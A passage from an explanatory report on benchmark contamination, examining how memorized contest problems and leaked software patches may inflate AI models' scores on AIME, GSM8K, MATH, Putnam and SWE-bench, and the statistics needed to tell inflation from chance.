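| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 41.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 33.3 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | 11.7 | 5.8 |
| Top 1% of contestants | 84.4 | 66.8 |

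None of these models could have memorized the 2025 papers, yet o3-mini scored slightly above the figure for the top 1% of contestants on both. In February 2025, Balunovic and colleagues concluded that reasoning models' results on older contests carried over well to new ones. This is compatible with their later finding of contamination, because a model that scores 85% on an old paper can still score 70% on a new one.

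### New problems that resemble old ones

A new contest can contain problems already posted online. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's web research tool, Deep Research, to look for such cases. They found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems, mostly on question-and-answer sites.

One match is a question on Mathematics Stack Exchange about counting all sets with the same least common multiple. It appears to correspond to the problem about the divisors of 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly after faulty working. Such pages can act as semantic duplicates, so the model may have seen the method before the contest, though a page about the general method wouldn't have given it the answer, 237.

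Balunovic and colleagues say that the matches are mostly easier problems and don't affect the overall results. The problems' positions suggest that they are easier, since six of the eight are among the first seven on their paper and AIME problems generally get harder as the paper goes on. If a model would have solved 90% of the eight without help, perfect recall would add 2.7 points (8/30 × 10). It would add 13.3 points for a weaker model that would have solved only half of them, so memorization could still inflate a weaker model's score on a new contest.

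As with programming contests, a comparison between years largely cancels out the effect of such look-alikes, since AIME 2024 presumably had some too.

### How much thirty problems can show

Before treating a gap between two papers as inflation, a reader needs to know how large a gap could arise by chance. The 30 problems on an AIME are a small sample of the problems that its setters could have chosen. Suppose a model can solve 80% of all such problems and always fails the rest. Its score on a random set of 30 has a standard error of

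√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073

or 7.3 percentage points. The difference between two years has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, or 10.3 points. A gap of 15 points for one model is therefore only about one and a half standard errors from zero.

The human correction reduces this error somewhat, because a contest with unusually easy problems tends to be easy for people too, but it can't remove luck that affects only models.

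#### Why repeated answers help so little

Balunovic and colleagues collect four answers to each of 30 problems and calculate their confidence intervals as if the 120 answers were independent trials. For a score of 80%, that gives a standard error of 3.7 points, half of the 7.3 above. But further attempts at the same problem measure only how reliably the model solves that problem, not how it would do on a different one.

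Suppose a model solves 20 of the 30 problems every time, 8 half the time and 2 never, for an average of 80%. The table shows the two sources of error separately for this model, in percentage points.

| Answers per problem | Error from chance in the answers | Error from the choice of problems | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

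Going from one answer per problem to four helps a little, and more answers add almost nothing. If a model always gives the same answer to a problem, repetition doesn't help, and the full 7.3 points remain.

The published intervals show how much a score would vary if the model were run on the same test again. The MathArena team checked the intervals in *Beyond Benchmarks* by simulating 1,000 repeats of each test, and the 95% intervals contained the true average 96% of the time. But the simulation kept the same problems, so it doesn't show that the intervals are wide enough for comparing scores from different years' contests.

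Pooling the four answer contests of 2025, which had 130 problems in total, reduces the standard error at a score of 80% to about 3.5 points. Inflation of 5 points would still be difficult to detect, because scores on the older contests also have sampling error.

#### What many models add

Balunovic and colleagues tested every model on the same two exams, so most of the models could lie above the human line by chance. If AIME 2024 happened to suit language models better than people, every model's score would appear inflated.

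Suppose each model's gap has a standard error of 10 points, and half of the variance comes from chance in the contest papers, which are the same for all models. The average gap over 50 models then has a standard error of √(50 + 50/50), or 7.1 points. Testing 50 models instead of one therefore reduces the standard error by less than a third. An average gap of 15 points would be about two standard errors from zero.

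Comparisons between models are more informative, because luck in the choice of problems raises or lowers all their scores together. QwQ-32B-Preview's gap was 20 to 30 points larger than the typical inflated model's on the same papers, so an unusually easy 2024 paper can't fully explain it. HMMT provides another pair of papers from the same two years. Its smaller gaps show that the models weren't simply better at all contests from 2024, though this second pair has its own sampling error.

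A model whose training data ended before February 2024 would be a useful control, since it can't have seen either AIME. Zheng and colleagues list a cutoff of September 2023 for o3-mini. If models with such early cutoffs lie on the human line and models with later cutoffs lie well above it, leaked problems probably explain the gap. If the models with early cutoffs lie equally far above the line, the exam papers themselves are the more likely explanation.

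#### Differences in how people run the test

The test setup can also change a score. Claude Opus 4.6 did poorly on one set of hard problems until the MathArena team switched on an outdated setting, and it then rarely ran out of room for its answers. Gemini 3 Flash did worse when the prompt included "think step by step". On Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 25% to 50% when the team raised the limit on tool calls from 20 to 200.

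These effects are as large as the suspected inflation on AIME 2024, so a gap between a developer's own score on an old contest and an outsider's score on a new one may reflect a difference in setup. Both scores should come from the same tester, using the same settings.

### An early test on the AMC

Before MathArena existed, Microsoft tested its own 14-billion-parameter model, Phi-4, on the AMC 10 and AMC 12 of November 2024 (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024, *Phi-4 Technical Report*). These multiple-choice contests took place after the team had collected all its training data. The team also settled the model's training settings before running the test, so it could not pick a version that happened to do well on it.

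Phi-4 scored 80.4% on MATH, a collection of older competition problems, compared with 74.6% for the much larger GPT-4o. On the new AMC, Phi-4's average score over four tests and 100 runs was also higher than those of larger leading models. Abdin and colleagues conclude that contamination, which could have explained such a high MATH score from a small model, wasn't the cause.

The result shows that leaked problems don't fully explain Phi-4's strong ranking. It isn't enough to estimate how many points Phi-4's MATH score was inflated by, because the two tests differ in difficulty and format and there is no older AMC score for comparison. The published error bars cover variation between runs but not variation from the choice of problems.

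QwQ-32B-Preview had the largest AIME gap in MathArena's comparison, but it averaged 124.5 out of 150 on the same AMC papers. A model may therefore be capable at mathematics even when there is evidence that one of its scores is inflated.

### Proofs from before and after the cutoff

Remembering an answer helps less in contests that require proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 145 problems from six proof contests held between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1-0528 each wrote one proof per problem, and experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7. All three models had lower mean and median grades on problems from contests held after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones.

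Ma and colleagues offer two possible explanations, contamination or difficulty with new kinds of problems, and a third is that the mix of contests changed. The Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, supplied 36 of the 116 problems from 2022 to 2024 but none of the 29 from 2025, because it takes place in December. Of the six contests, the models did best on the Putnam, with an average of 3.09, and worst on the tests that select the American IMO team, with an average of 1.26. Those selection tests made up 21% of the 2025 problems but only 10% of the earlier ones.

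The averages for the other four contests must lie between 1.26 and 3.09, so the change in the mix of contests alone would make the average grade 0.2 to 0.6 points lower on the 2025 problems than on the earlier ones. This calculation fits Gemini 2.5 Pro best, since Zheng and colleagues list its cutoff as January 2025. A model with an earlier cutoff would have some 2024 problems in its clean group, possibly including that year's Putnam.

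The clean group is also small. If grades have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the difference in average grade between the 116 older and 29 newer problems has a standard error of about 0.5 points. The drop would have to exceed one point to make chance an unlikely explanation, and be larger still to allow for the change in mix. All three models also faced nearly the same recent problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate tests would be.

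### Olympiad scores that memory can't explain

The strongest evidence against memorization is the improvement in models' scores on the USAMO, which has new problems each year. The best model released before USAMO 2025 scored just under 5% on it. A year later, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on USAMO 2026 and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%. The 2026 contest took place on 21 and 22 March, so scores from models released after that are less safe from contamination. The table shows scores from *Beyond Benchmarks* and the month of each model's release report.

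| Model | Release report | USAMO 2026 | Could the contest be in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 98.2% | Not excluded by the release date |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 95.2% | Very unlikely |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 74.4% | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 60.7% | Not excluded by the release date |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 47.0% | No |

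Even if GPT-5.4 came out on the last day of March, that was only nine days after the contest, which left very little time to add the problems to its training. Its score is therefore good evidence, though a strict rule based on release dates might exclude it. GPT-5.5's score counts as clean only if the model's training cutoff was before 21 March 2026.

Excluding both OpenAI models, the best score rose from under 5% to 74.4% in a year. A USAMO has only six problems, so the standard error of Gemini's score could be as high as 18 points. The rise is about 69 points, more than three times the largest plausible standard error of the difference. An easier exam may have contributed, but only an extraordinarily easy one would explain a rise of that size.

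GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 graded each of the 2026 proofs against a detailed scheme, and the lowest of the three grades usually counted. The MathArena team then reviewed every solution, but relied on the models to find errors in long calculations in the two geometry problems. GPT-5.4 also graded its own proofs, but this doesn't seem to have mattered much, since the other two models gave them 95.2% and 95.8%. Self-grading may have mattered more for the others. Gemini gave its own proofs 85.7%, compared with 74.4% after human review, although it graded Claude's proofs generously too.

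#### The Putnam and the IMO

The Putnam result has better independent grading. The organizers gave the MathArena team the December 2025 problems at the time of the contest and agreed to grade six AI submissions. The official jury used the same graders and marking rules as for the students, but the graders knew the solutions came from AI systems. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2, working inside a program that repeatedly checked and revised its proofs, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

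The team used models that were already available when the contest took place, so the contest problems could not have been in their training data. The score measures the model together with its checking program, and the model alone would probably have scored lower in a single attempt.

Results from the July 2025 IMO varied widely between systems. In MathArena's own grading, GPT-5 did best with 16 of 42 points, three short of a bronze medal, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was next with 13.3. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and chose one by comparing them in pairs. One grader estimated that without this selection the scores would have been below 10%. GPT-5 came out in August, after the contest, so it could have been trained on its problems, but it lost most of the points.

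Companies reported much better results from other systems. Ma and colleagues list a Gemini system and unreleased OpenAI systems as having reached gold-medal level at the same IMO. Google DeepMind described its gold-medal standard as official when it announced the result. OpenAI's result is harder for outsiders to check, because the system wasn't public. Google later let the MathArena team test the version of Gemini behind its result on another contest.

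#### When scores approach the maximum

The leading models now score so high on the AIME that contamination can add little. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes Claude Opus 4.6 as nearly perfect on AIME 2026, which took place in the month the model was released. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026, but it was released after both contests. A model that would solve 95% of an unseen AIME can gain at most 5 points from a leak. The gaps of 10 to 20 points on AIME 2024 therefore can't be assumed for these models, though smaller models' scores can still be inflated by that much.

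Harder benchmarks built from old problems again raise the possibility of contamination. The MathArena team built one, Apex, from 12 contest problems of 2025 that four leading models had failed at every attempt. The best model now scores 80% on it, but every model released later could have trained on those problems, so the score may reflect contamination as well as progress. Selecting problems that models had failed also makes some improvement likely by chance, since a model that solves a problem one time in ten will usually fail four attempts in a row.

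Project Euler is harder to memorize because it regularly adds puzzles and forbids publishing the answers. In 2025, GPT-5 solved 55% of 20 recent puzzles when it could run code. By 2026, models had found the correct answer to every puzzle in MathArena's current set.

Even an uncontaminated contest score may overstate how reliable a model is in other mathematics. The MathArena team altered true statements from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passed if it pointed out the error or said that it couldn't find a proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 16.2% on this test, after scoring 74.4% on an olympiad it can't have seen. Asking for a proof encouraged the model to give one. When a different prompt asked whether each statement in a mixed set was true or false, the same model judged 71% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

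## Testing on altered versions of known problems

Contests from different years vary in difficulty, so a gap between a model's scores on them is hard to interpret. A tester can partly avoid this by changing something in an old problem. If a model solves the published version but fails the altered one, it may have relied on memory. The test needs only questions and answers, so it also works on finished models, where partial-prompt tests reveal little.

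### Four ways to alter a problem

The earlier question was to count the positive integers below 1000 that are multiples of 7 but not of 5. There are 142 multiples of 7 in that range, and 28 of them are also multiples of 5, which leaves 114.

| Alteration | New version | Answer | What still helps from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | A printer numbers tickets from 1 to 999. How many tickets have a number that divides by 7 but not by 5? | 114 | The answer and the method |
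| New numbers | How many positive integers below 2000 are multiples of 11 but not of 3? | 181 − 60 = 121 | The method |
| New condition | How many positive integers below 1000 are multiples of 7 but have no digit 5? | 142 − 38 = 104 | Very little |
| New problem of the same kind | How many positive integers below 500 are squares or cubes? | 22 + 7 − 2 = 27 | General practice |

The ticket version is no harder than the original, so a model that fails only that version depends on the wording. But a model that recognizes the original problem in the story can still recall the original answer, 114, so a steady score after rewording doesn't rule out memorization. With new numbers, 114 is no longer correct, and a lower score suggests that the model had memorized the answer, unless the new calculation is harder.

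A remembered method also fails on the digit version, because subtracting the multiples of 35 no longer works. But this version is harder for everyone, since the solver has to find the 38 multiples of 7 that contain the digit 5. A wholly new problem has no original to remember, but the tester then has to compare two groups of problems, which must be equally hard.

A model can also fail an altered problem because it is *brittle*, meaning that small changes cause it to make mistakes whether or not it has memorized anything. In an example from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Adding irrelevant remarks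 like this lowered the scores of all the models tested, in one case by more than 65%. In a follow-up test, the prompt also contained eight solved versions of the same question without the remark. Some models did much better, but others hardly improved. The prompt had shown those models the right method, so a lack of memory or method can't explain their failure.

### New problems matched to an old set

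The most careful attempt to keep difficulty equal concerns GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with 1,319 test questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from language models. The writers matched the number of solution steps in GSM8K, and Zhang and colleagues then discarded problems until the answers were also similar in size.

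"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" checked in three ways whether its new problems matched those in GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. The difference of 0.29 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.4, so there is no sign that the new set is harder, though a small difference could have gone unnoticed. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's release, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, scored about the same on both sets. This check is weak, because both models solve so few of these problems that their scores had little room to fall.

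The largest drops were about 8 points. For a model that solves 80% of both sets, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of only 1.6 points, so an 8-point drop is clearly real, but a 2-point drop might be due to chance. Scores dropped for Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's at almost every size, but barely changed for the leading models of the time.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't fall. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the data for that model alone, and suspect instead that strong models can solve the problems whether or not they have seen them. In the inflation formula, *a* was already close to *m*. Even models with inflated scores could solve new problems. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of GSM1k.

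Memorization explains only part of the drops in score. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. A Mistral model that other researchers had trained further on mathematics had one of the largest drops, yet it assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability, and their training data contained a few GSM8K problems, but their scores hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems or chose between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

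All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the problems are far easier than the AIME. The study is now mainly useful as an example of how to match two problem sets.

### Changing names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates in which a program can replace the names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 tests of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them. Twenty-one of the models scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the altered tests, often by more than a standard deviation. Changing only the names had little effect on the average score, but changing the numbers lowered it.

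Models that remembered answers would show this pattern, because a remembered answer stays correct when the names change but not when the numbers do. Trouble with arithmetic would produce the same pattern if the new numbers were harder to work with, so Mirzadeh and colleagues chose ranges close to those in GSM8K. The agreement among 21 models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same 100 original questions, which might happen to have easy numbers.

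Mirzadeh and colleagues also treat the spread in scores across the 50 tests as a sign of fragile reasoning. The best and worst scores for Google's Gemma2-9B were more than 12 points apart, but chance could account for much of that gap. If a model solves 80% of questions, its score on 100 separate questions has a standard error of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 18 points. The expected gap here is smaller because the tests all reuse the same 100 templates.

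#### Problems the model was allowed to train on

The MATH collection allows a better control because it is split into a training set and a test set. Developers openly train on the first and are not supposed to train on the second. If memorization causes scores to fall on altered problems, the drop should be larger for problems adapted from the training set. If models are merely brittle, or the altered problems are harder, scores should drop by similar amounts on both sets.

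*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) altered 279 of the hardest MATH problems, 164 from the training set and 115 from the test set. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each problem, both with answers that differ from the original. The small change, usually to the numbers, leaves the original method working, while the hard change alters few words but makes that method fail. The table gives percentage scores for five of the 18 models tested.

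| Model | Training part: original / small change | Test part: original / small change | All problems: original / hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.9 / 93.3 | 94.8 / 97.4 | 94.3 / 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9 / 61.0 | 64.3 / 63.5 | 67.0 / 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 59.1 / 50.0 | 58.3 / 53.9 | 58.8 / 27.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1 / 35.4 | 24.3 / 26.1 | 36.6 / 10.0 |
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 / 7.3 | 5.2 / 7.8 | 21.2 / 5.7 |

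MetaMath-13B shows the pattern expected from memorization. When the problems were changed slightly, its score fell 25 points on the training part but did not fall on the test part, so the new versions can't simply be harder. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B show a milder form of the same pattern. The score of o1-mini, the only reasoning model in the table, hardly changed on the training part and rose slightly on the test part.

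The result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is less clear. Wu and colleagues found that its base version could complete many MATH problems from fragments, yet small changes to the problems lowered the Instruct model's score on the test part by only 4.4 points, or five problems. Either memorization had added little to its score, or the model had also learned methods that still worked on the changed problems.

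### Changing the method

The hard changes lowered every model's score, and o1-mini's fell by almost 16 points. But Huang and colleagues themselves say the new problems are more difficult, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also describes them as harder. The problem writers often raised the degree of a polynomial, made a number too large for trial and error, or removed a symmetry that had simplified the problem. Human scores on both versions would show how much of the drop comes from added difficulty.

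o1-mini's score fell by 14.6 points on altered problems from the training part of MATH and by 17.4 points on those from the test part. If the fall came mainly from memorizing the training problems, the first drop should be larger, so the comparison suggests that the altered problems were harder or that the model is brittle. This isn't decisive, because the test part is also public and o1-mini may have trained on both.

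#### Wrong answers that fit the old problem

The errors can help distinguish between the explanations. In one MATH problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. The altered version gives the presenters an order and asks for the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. Of the 720 ordered choices, 20 qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the original answer, 1/12, in some attempts.

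Answers like this made up less than 10% of most models' errors on the hard versions, although o1-mini and two Gemini models were above that. Huang and colleagues also read 20 failures by hand and judged that memorization caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. If the 40% held for all of o1-mini's errors, memorization would have lowered its score by about 8 or 9 points. With only 20 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 14 points.

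Huang and colleagues use a broad definition of memorization, which includes applying a familiar method without checking that it still fits. They found almost no answers that repeated an old solution's text. Even giving the old answer doesn't prove that a model memorized the original problem, because someone who has never seen the original can misread the altered version in the same way. A model that answers 114 to the digit question may have taken "no digit 5" to mean "not a multiple of 5". To tell the difference, a tester needs to know how often the same wrong answer comes from models whose training data ended before the original was published. Recent contests suit this comparison better than MATH, which is older than nearly all the models worth testing.

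### Rewording and chance findings

The five researchers who built MathArena also tested rewording on olympiad problems, in *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025). In each problem, a model has to construct something, such as a 10 × 10 matrix with certain properties, and a program checks whether it meets the conditions. The set has 121 problems in 455 versions with different numbers. The team had GPT-4o reword the problem statements and compared 12 models' scores on the original and new wordings.

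Scores on the two wordings were nearly the same for all the models except o1-mini, which scored 4.0 points lower after rewording (margin of error 3.6 points). On its own, this gap would be statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.026). But 12 separate tests at the usual 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹²). The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.4%, and the gap is no longer significant.

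The result doesn't rule out that the models had memorized the contest originals. Balunović and colleagues had already rewritten many of the problems as construction tasks, so both versions in the comparison may have differed from the published wording. If a model had memorized the original text, the first round of changes might already have made that memory useless.

#### Requiring every version to be right

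Some studies count a problem as solved only if the model solves every version of it. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024) introduced such a measure for MATH and defined the *reasoning gap* as the percentage drop from the ordinary score to this stricter one. According to Huang and colleagues, the gaps in that study ranged from 58% to 80%.

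Much of a reasoning gap can come from ordinary unreliability. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each version of a problem, including the original, and its successes are independent. Its chance of solving the original and all three altered versions is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The relative drop from 80% to 41% is a reasoning gap of 49%, although the model does equally well on every version and has memorized nothing.

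On MathConstruct, o3-mini averaged 60.5% over all versions but solved every version of only 41.3% of the problems. This gap shows that the model is unreliable, but it doesn't show whether it had memorized any problems, because the test includes no separate score for the original versions. Changing the numbers in a problem can also make it considerably easier or harder. In a side experiment on ten of the problems, a Gemini reasoning model solved nearly all the very small versions and did worse as the required answers got longer.

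### When the method has leaked too

Balunovic and colleagues object in *MathArena* that altered problems still require the same reasoning as the originals. A model that learned to solve the original during training therefore keeps an advantage on the altered version, and the test misses that part of the score inflation. Balunovic and colleagues use new contests instead.

The shared reasoning is also the main strength of altered problems, because each original serves as a control for its altered version, so the choice of problems matters much less. If a model's result changes on only 4 of 30 AIME problems, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about √4/30, or 6.7 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for exams from two different years. Testing several altered versions of each problem would reduce the error further.

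An experiment with a known leak shows how much contamination a comparison of scores on original and altered problems can miss. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) altered 100 problems from the Putnam contest. It changed numbers in 37 of them and only the variable names and wording in the other 63. For example, in a problem about a grid of points with coordinates up to 2011, it replaced 2011 with 4680, which changed the answer from 10,053 to 23,398.

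They then trained a model on the original problems until it stopped improving. Its score rose from 23% to 80% on the originals and from 12% to 33% on the altered versions. This contamination added 57 points to the score on the originals but widened the gap between the two scores by only 36 points, from 11 to 47, because the score on the altered versions also rose by 21 points, as Balunovic and colleagues' objection predicts.

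The experiment also shows that recall can depend closely on a problem's wording. The answers to 63 of the altered problems hadn't changed, so a model that recognized them could have scored over 60% from memory alone, but this one scored 33%. Schaeffer and colleagues saw a more extreme effect in small models, which solved almost none of the problems they had memorized after those problems were reworded. Stronger models may recognize reworded problems more easily.

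If the new numbers don't make the problems harder, the gap between a model's scores on the original and renumbered problems is a minimum estimate of how much the original score is inflated. A fresh contest can also reveal an advantage from leaked methods, but differences in difficulty and chance make its results less certain.

### Reasoning models from 2025 onwards

Most models in these studies are from 2024 or earlier, but Gulati and colleagues included three from January 2025, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on its reasoning model's solutions. The 32-billion-parameter version, based on Qwen, fell from 33% on the original problems to 24% on the altered ones. A smaller Qwen version fell from 23% to 12%, and a Llama version from 19% to 7%. OpenAI's older o1-preview fell from 51% to 43%. The paper's abstract gives o1-preview's drop as 19.6 points, but the scores in its table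 differ by only 8.

Gulati and colleagues consider several of these falls statistically significant, but their intervals come from repeating the test with new versions of the same 100 problems, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. If a model's result changes on 20 of the 100, that choice gives the difference a standard error of about 4.5 points. In that case, the falls of 11 and 12 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but o1-preview's is less certain. The falls may also reflect brittleness, which the test can't rule out because it includes no problems that the models are known not to have seen.

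There is less evidence on stronger models. Balunović and colleagues left o1 and o3-mini out of their rewording test. In a September 2025 update, they reported that GPT-5 averaged 82.0% over all versions of the MathConstruct problems, but they did not report its score on reworded problems or how often it solved every version of a problem. None of these studies covers a model from 2026.

Anyone could fill part of this gap by changing the numbers in an old AIME exam and computing the new answers with a program. The result would be informative even for a model that scores near the maximum. If a model scored 95% on the original and 93% on the altered version, and the new numbers were no easier, remembered answers could explain only about 2 points of the original score, although remembered methods could explain more.

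## Checking agentic software tests for the same problem

Leaked problems could explain part of why AI systems score higher on short-answer tests than on agentic ones. But if agentic scores are inflated too, correcting only the contest scores would make the gap look smaller than it is. The best-known agentic tests also use tasks from public websites, where anyone can find the solutions.

### From a bug report to a test task

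SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Users of a project report a fault as an *issue*, and a programmer proposes a change to the code, called a *patch*, which the project's maintainers may accept. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how a resolved issue becomes a task. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the two sets of tests used to grade its patch. The patch has to pass both sets. The first fails on the old code and should pass on repaired code, while the second checks that everything else still works.

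For example, Django, a Python framework for building websites, once accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Its patterns for valid usernames ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The accepted patch replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text. A model can derive this fix from the issue and knowledge of Python, but it can also reproduce it from training data, because the repaired line became part of Django. Training data that includes Django's later source code therefore contains the solution, even if the developer has removed every copy of SWE-bench.

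Many of the original tasks were unfair or vague. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each task, and kept 500 as *SWE-bench Verified*. Developers then reported scores on this version for most new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting them because, it said, models had seen some of the solutions and some of the tests were still faulty.

### What the models remembered

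OpenAI looked for leaks by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. It gave GPT-5 the task, the accepted patch and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. GPT-5 could change its approach after each answer. One judge model rated how much task-specific information the tested model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't included too much of it in its questions. OpenAI concluded that all three models had been trained on at least some of the tasks or patches.

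Some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others. When given only the identification number of the Django username task, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out both corrected patterns and the line numbers of the changes. The prompt did not mention usernames, so this is clear evidence of memorization.

Given part of another issue's title, GPT-5.2 reproduced the patch's two new lines exactly. OpenAI counts this as reproducing the exact patch, but the model put the lines too early in the function, where they would reject valid logins on sites that identify users by something other than a username.

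The example for Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence. The model quoted several lines of Astropy, an astronomy library, along with the comment above them. The patch deleted those lines, so they belong to the old code, which a model working on the task can read anyway. The quotation shows that Claude was trained on Astropy's code, but not that it memorized the fix.

OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks produced strong evidence of memory, so these results don't give the leaked share *f* in the inflation formula. They also don't show how much the leaks helped, since a strong model could probably correct the username pattern without them.

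### Why faulty tests make memory more valuable

For the other half of its audit, OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 49 of these tasks, the tests require details that the issue doesn't specify. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests cover more than the issue does. One of these is based on a patch to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three separate bugs. The tests check all three, but the task describes only one. The remaining seven tasks have other problems.

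The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, but the audit didn't cover 362 of those 500. Choosing tasks that o3 often failed also made the audit likely to find tests that are too strict. Tests that accept wrong work produce passes, so most of them would have fallen outside the sample.

Leaks raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, but the two errors don't reliably cancel. When a test has a hidden requirement, even an excellent model will usually fail without some knowledge of the accepted patch. In the inflation formula, *a* is close to zero for such a task, so a leak can add almost the task's full value. A model that has seen more of the patches then scores higher than an equally capable one that has seen fewer.

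OpenAI describes one such case, a Django task whose tests need a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible. Together they are worth 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, though memory may not explain all of these solutions.

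Later scores strengthen the suspicion. Anthropic reported 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, so the model failed 20 of the 500 tasks in an average run. Even if all 20 were among the 82 faulty ones, it passed the other 62. OpenAI had described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person. It's hard to explain 62 passes by guessing alone, although some of the faults may be less serious than OpenAI thought, and a model that knows a project's conventions may guess what the tests require. Claude Opus 5's training data also runs to May 2026, long after the maintainers accepted the patches.

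### The faults in SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI, as a replacement. Pro's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. When OpenAI questioned models about Pro in the same way, it found fewer and milder leaks, and no model reproduced a complete patch.

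About five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The other 445 tasks went through only the automatic filter, so the true number could be higher.

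Some faults in Pro lower scores by making good work fail. These are overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading instructions. Tests that check too little raise scores by letting incomplete repairs pass. The agents judged this to be the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Subtracting these tasks from the totals leaves 23% to 25% of tasks with faults that mostly lower scores.

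Models can pass some of the "broken" tasks. The best model had already scored 80.3%, and the highest possible score without passing any of those tasks is 75% to 77%, so it must have passed at least 25 to 35 of them. The July audit assessed the quality of the tasks and did not test whether models passed them from memory.

### Scores without the suspect tasks

Anthropic tried to measure the effect of memorization directly for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026. It had filtered the training data but still saw signs of memorization in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual (which covers nine programming languages). In one case, the model worked out and tested its own fix, then ended up with helper functions identical to those in the accepted patch.

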